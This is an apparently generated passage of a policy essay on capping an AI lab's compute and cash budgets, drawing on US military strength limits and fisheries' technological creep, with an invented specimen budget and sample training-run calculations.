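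American law also allows some departure from the authorised strength, since nobody can hit a number exactly. The Secretary of Defense may depart from it by up to 3% in the national interest. The head of a single service may depart by up to 2%, and one who departs further must notify Congress promptly and then at least every 90 days. For a capabilities line of 50 million GPU-hours, 3% would be 1.5 million hours. That would absorb ordinary scheduling errors but add only enough compute for a run of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

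The American example also shows two risks. The count leaves out thirteen categories of personnel, including several kinds of mobilised reservist, so the force can grow well beyond the authorised number in a crisis. A council that exempted urgent work from its compute limit would create the same gap. In 2023, a Senate committee recommended fewer troops than the services had requested because it thought unreachable targets would encourage "quantity over quality" in recruiting. A safety team with far more compute hours than it can use might likewise run large, pointless experiments to avoid losing them.

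Soldiers are a more stable unit than GPU-hours. The proposed increase in their number for 2027 is about 3%, while a lab could double its compute in a year and also get more out of each hour. Fishing is a better guide to what happens when a unit becomes more productive.

Some fisheries limit how much boats may fish instead of how much they may catch. One measure of fishing effort is the kilowatt-day, which is engine power multiplied by days at sea, so a boat with a 500-kilowatt engine uses 50,000 kilowatt-days in 100 days. Like GPU-hours, kilowatt-days are easy to check but only loosely related to results. Owners who can't add days or engine power can buy better nets and electronics to catch more within the same limit. Fisheries scientists call this technological creep.

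Eigaard, Marchal and colleagues, in *Technological Development and Fisheries Management*, estimate that new technology makes commercial boats an average of 3.2% more effective each year. At that rate, a fixed limit permits 37% more fishing after ten years and twice as much after 22. Estimates differ by fleet, and *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* gives 1.4% a year for industrial fishing and 5% for small-scale fishing. A University of British Columbia release on research by Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly says that after a generation, ten boats have the fishing power that twenty had before. It adds that managers who regulate days and hours at sea usually ignore this effect. *How technical change has boosted fish aggregation device productivity*, on the French tuna fleet in the Indian Ocean, warns that modernised boats can undermine programmes meant to reduce fishing.

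AI methods improve far faster than fishing gear. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a compute limit weakens as much in one year as a fishing limit does in 35 years at 3.2% a year. Failing to revise a limit for five years would be a moderate mistake for a fisheries manager, but it would leave a council with almost no limit at all.

The council should review the cash and compute lines together, because a limit on one input encourages people to spend more on the others. If the council caps compute hours for capabilities research but gives the programme a generous staff budget, management will hire engineers who get more out of each hour. That hiring would be welcome in the safety programme, but in capabilities research it weakens the cap.

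Fisheries researchers have looked for better units of fishing effort. Marchal, Andersen and colleagues, in *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality*, found that details managers don't traditionally record, such as crew size and the length of net used per day, can greatly affect catches. Adjusting for them may make measured effort track fish deaths more closely. In a lab, the expert advisers' yearly measurement of algorithmic progress would be used to adjust the compute limit in the same way. A cash limit needs that adjustment and another for the price of chips, so it would usually weaken faster than a compute limit.

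### A specimen budget

The budget below is invented. The lab has 100 million H100-hours a year, the amount EFAI's founders are considering, and $150 million in cash. Evaluation means testing the lab's models, particularly for dangerous abilities.

| Line | Amount | Rule for transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 30 million GPU-hours | No hours may leave |
| Capabilities research | 50 million GPU-hours | Management may give hours to safety research or evaluation |
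| Evaluation | 15 million GPU-hours | Hours may leave only after a council vote |
| Reserve | 5 million GPU-hours | Only the council may allot it |
| Staff | $90 million, at least $30 million of it for safety research | The safety minimum may not be cut |
| Data, security, buildings and electricity | $60 million | Management may move money within this line |

Management may start a training run of up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP without a new vote. Any compute it rents with the cash counts against the allocation of the programme that uses it.

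The $30 million for safety staff would pay for about 150 people at $200,000 each. The team's chip-hours are equivalent to about 3,425 chips running all year, or about 23 chips a person, which a research team could plausibly keep busy. If it couldn't, its leader could exchange up to 3 million chip-hours for about $8 million more to spend on staff. The lab would rent those hours to outside users, so the capabilities programme would gain nothing from the safety team's shortage of people.

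*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* offers some support for a ban on transfers, which most economists would expect to be wasteful because trade usually moves a resource to where it is worth most. The paper extends Weitzman's analysis and finds that fixed quantities can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are poor substitutes. Trading is never the best method when the goods are complements or their benefits are independent of each other. Safety and capabilities research are arguably complements, since a more capable model makes it more valuable to know how that model can fail. The theory concerns regulation, not budget lines, so its support for the ban is only indirect.

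The FLOP formula gives the following results for three possible runs on H100s at 40% utilisation. The costs use the October transaction price of $2.74 an hour.

| Planned run | H100-hours needed | Fits the capabilities line? | Within the run limit? | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 14 million | Yes | Yes | $38 million |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 28 million | Yes | No | $77 million |
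| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | No | No | $192 million |

Management can start the smallest run by itself. The run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP uses little more than half of the capabilities line, but it exceeds the run limit, so it needs staged approval. The run of 10^26 FLOP exceeds both the run limit and the capabilities line. The council would have to waive the limit and find another 20 million hours. It can't take them from safety research, which leaves 5 million in the reserve and 15 million in evaluation. If the council took all of these, the lab would have barely enough hours to train the model and none left to test it or do other capabilities research. A delegate can see this from the budget without knowing how the model works.

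Each test can also catch a plan that the other misses. If the lab's engineers raised utilisation to 56%, the largest run would need only 50 million hours and would fit within its budget line. It would also fit if the capabilities programme could carry over 20 million unused hours from the year before. In both cases the plan would still go to the council under the run limit.

Now suppose the council had approved only money and the lab rented its chips. The cash line for capabilities compute would be $137 million, the cost of 50 million H100-hours at the October price. The run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would fit with $60 million to spare, and the lab would not have to ask the states. The run of 10^26 FLOP would be too expensive at first. But if rents fell by 35%, the cut that SpaceX made on some newer chips in November 2026, that run would cost $125 million and management could start it without a vote,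 although it would be more than three times the size that the specimen budget allows.

If the lab owns its chips, the cash line hardly limits management. If each H100 draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and electricity costs $0.10 a kilowatt-hour, the run of 10^26 FLOP adds about $9 million to the electricity bill. Management could even put all 100 million hours into one run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the $60 million line could cover the $13 million of electricity.

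Money can still disrupt the compute budget. If the price of electricity doubled, the lab would need another $13 million to run the same hours, and management might propose to avoid the expense by switching off the safety team's machines. The council should decide in advance which programme loses hours. In the specimen budget that would be capabilities research, and renting out 5 million of that programme's hours would bring in about $14 million.
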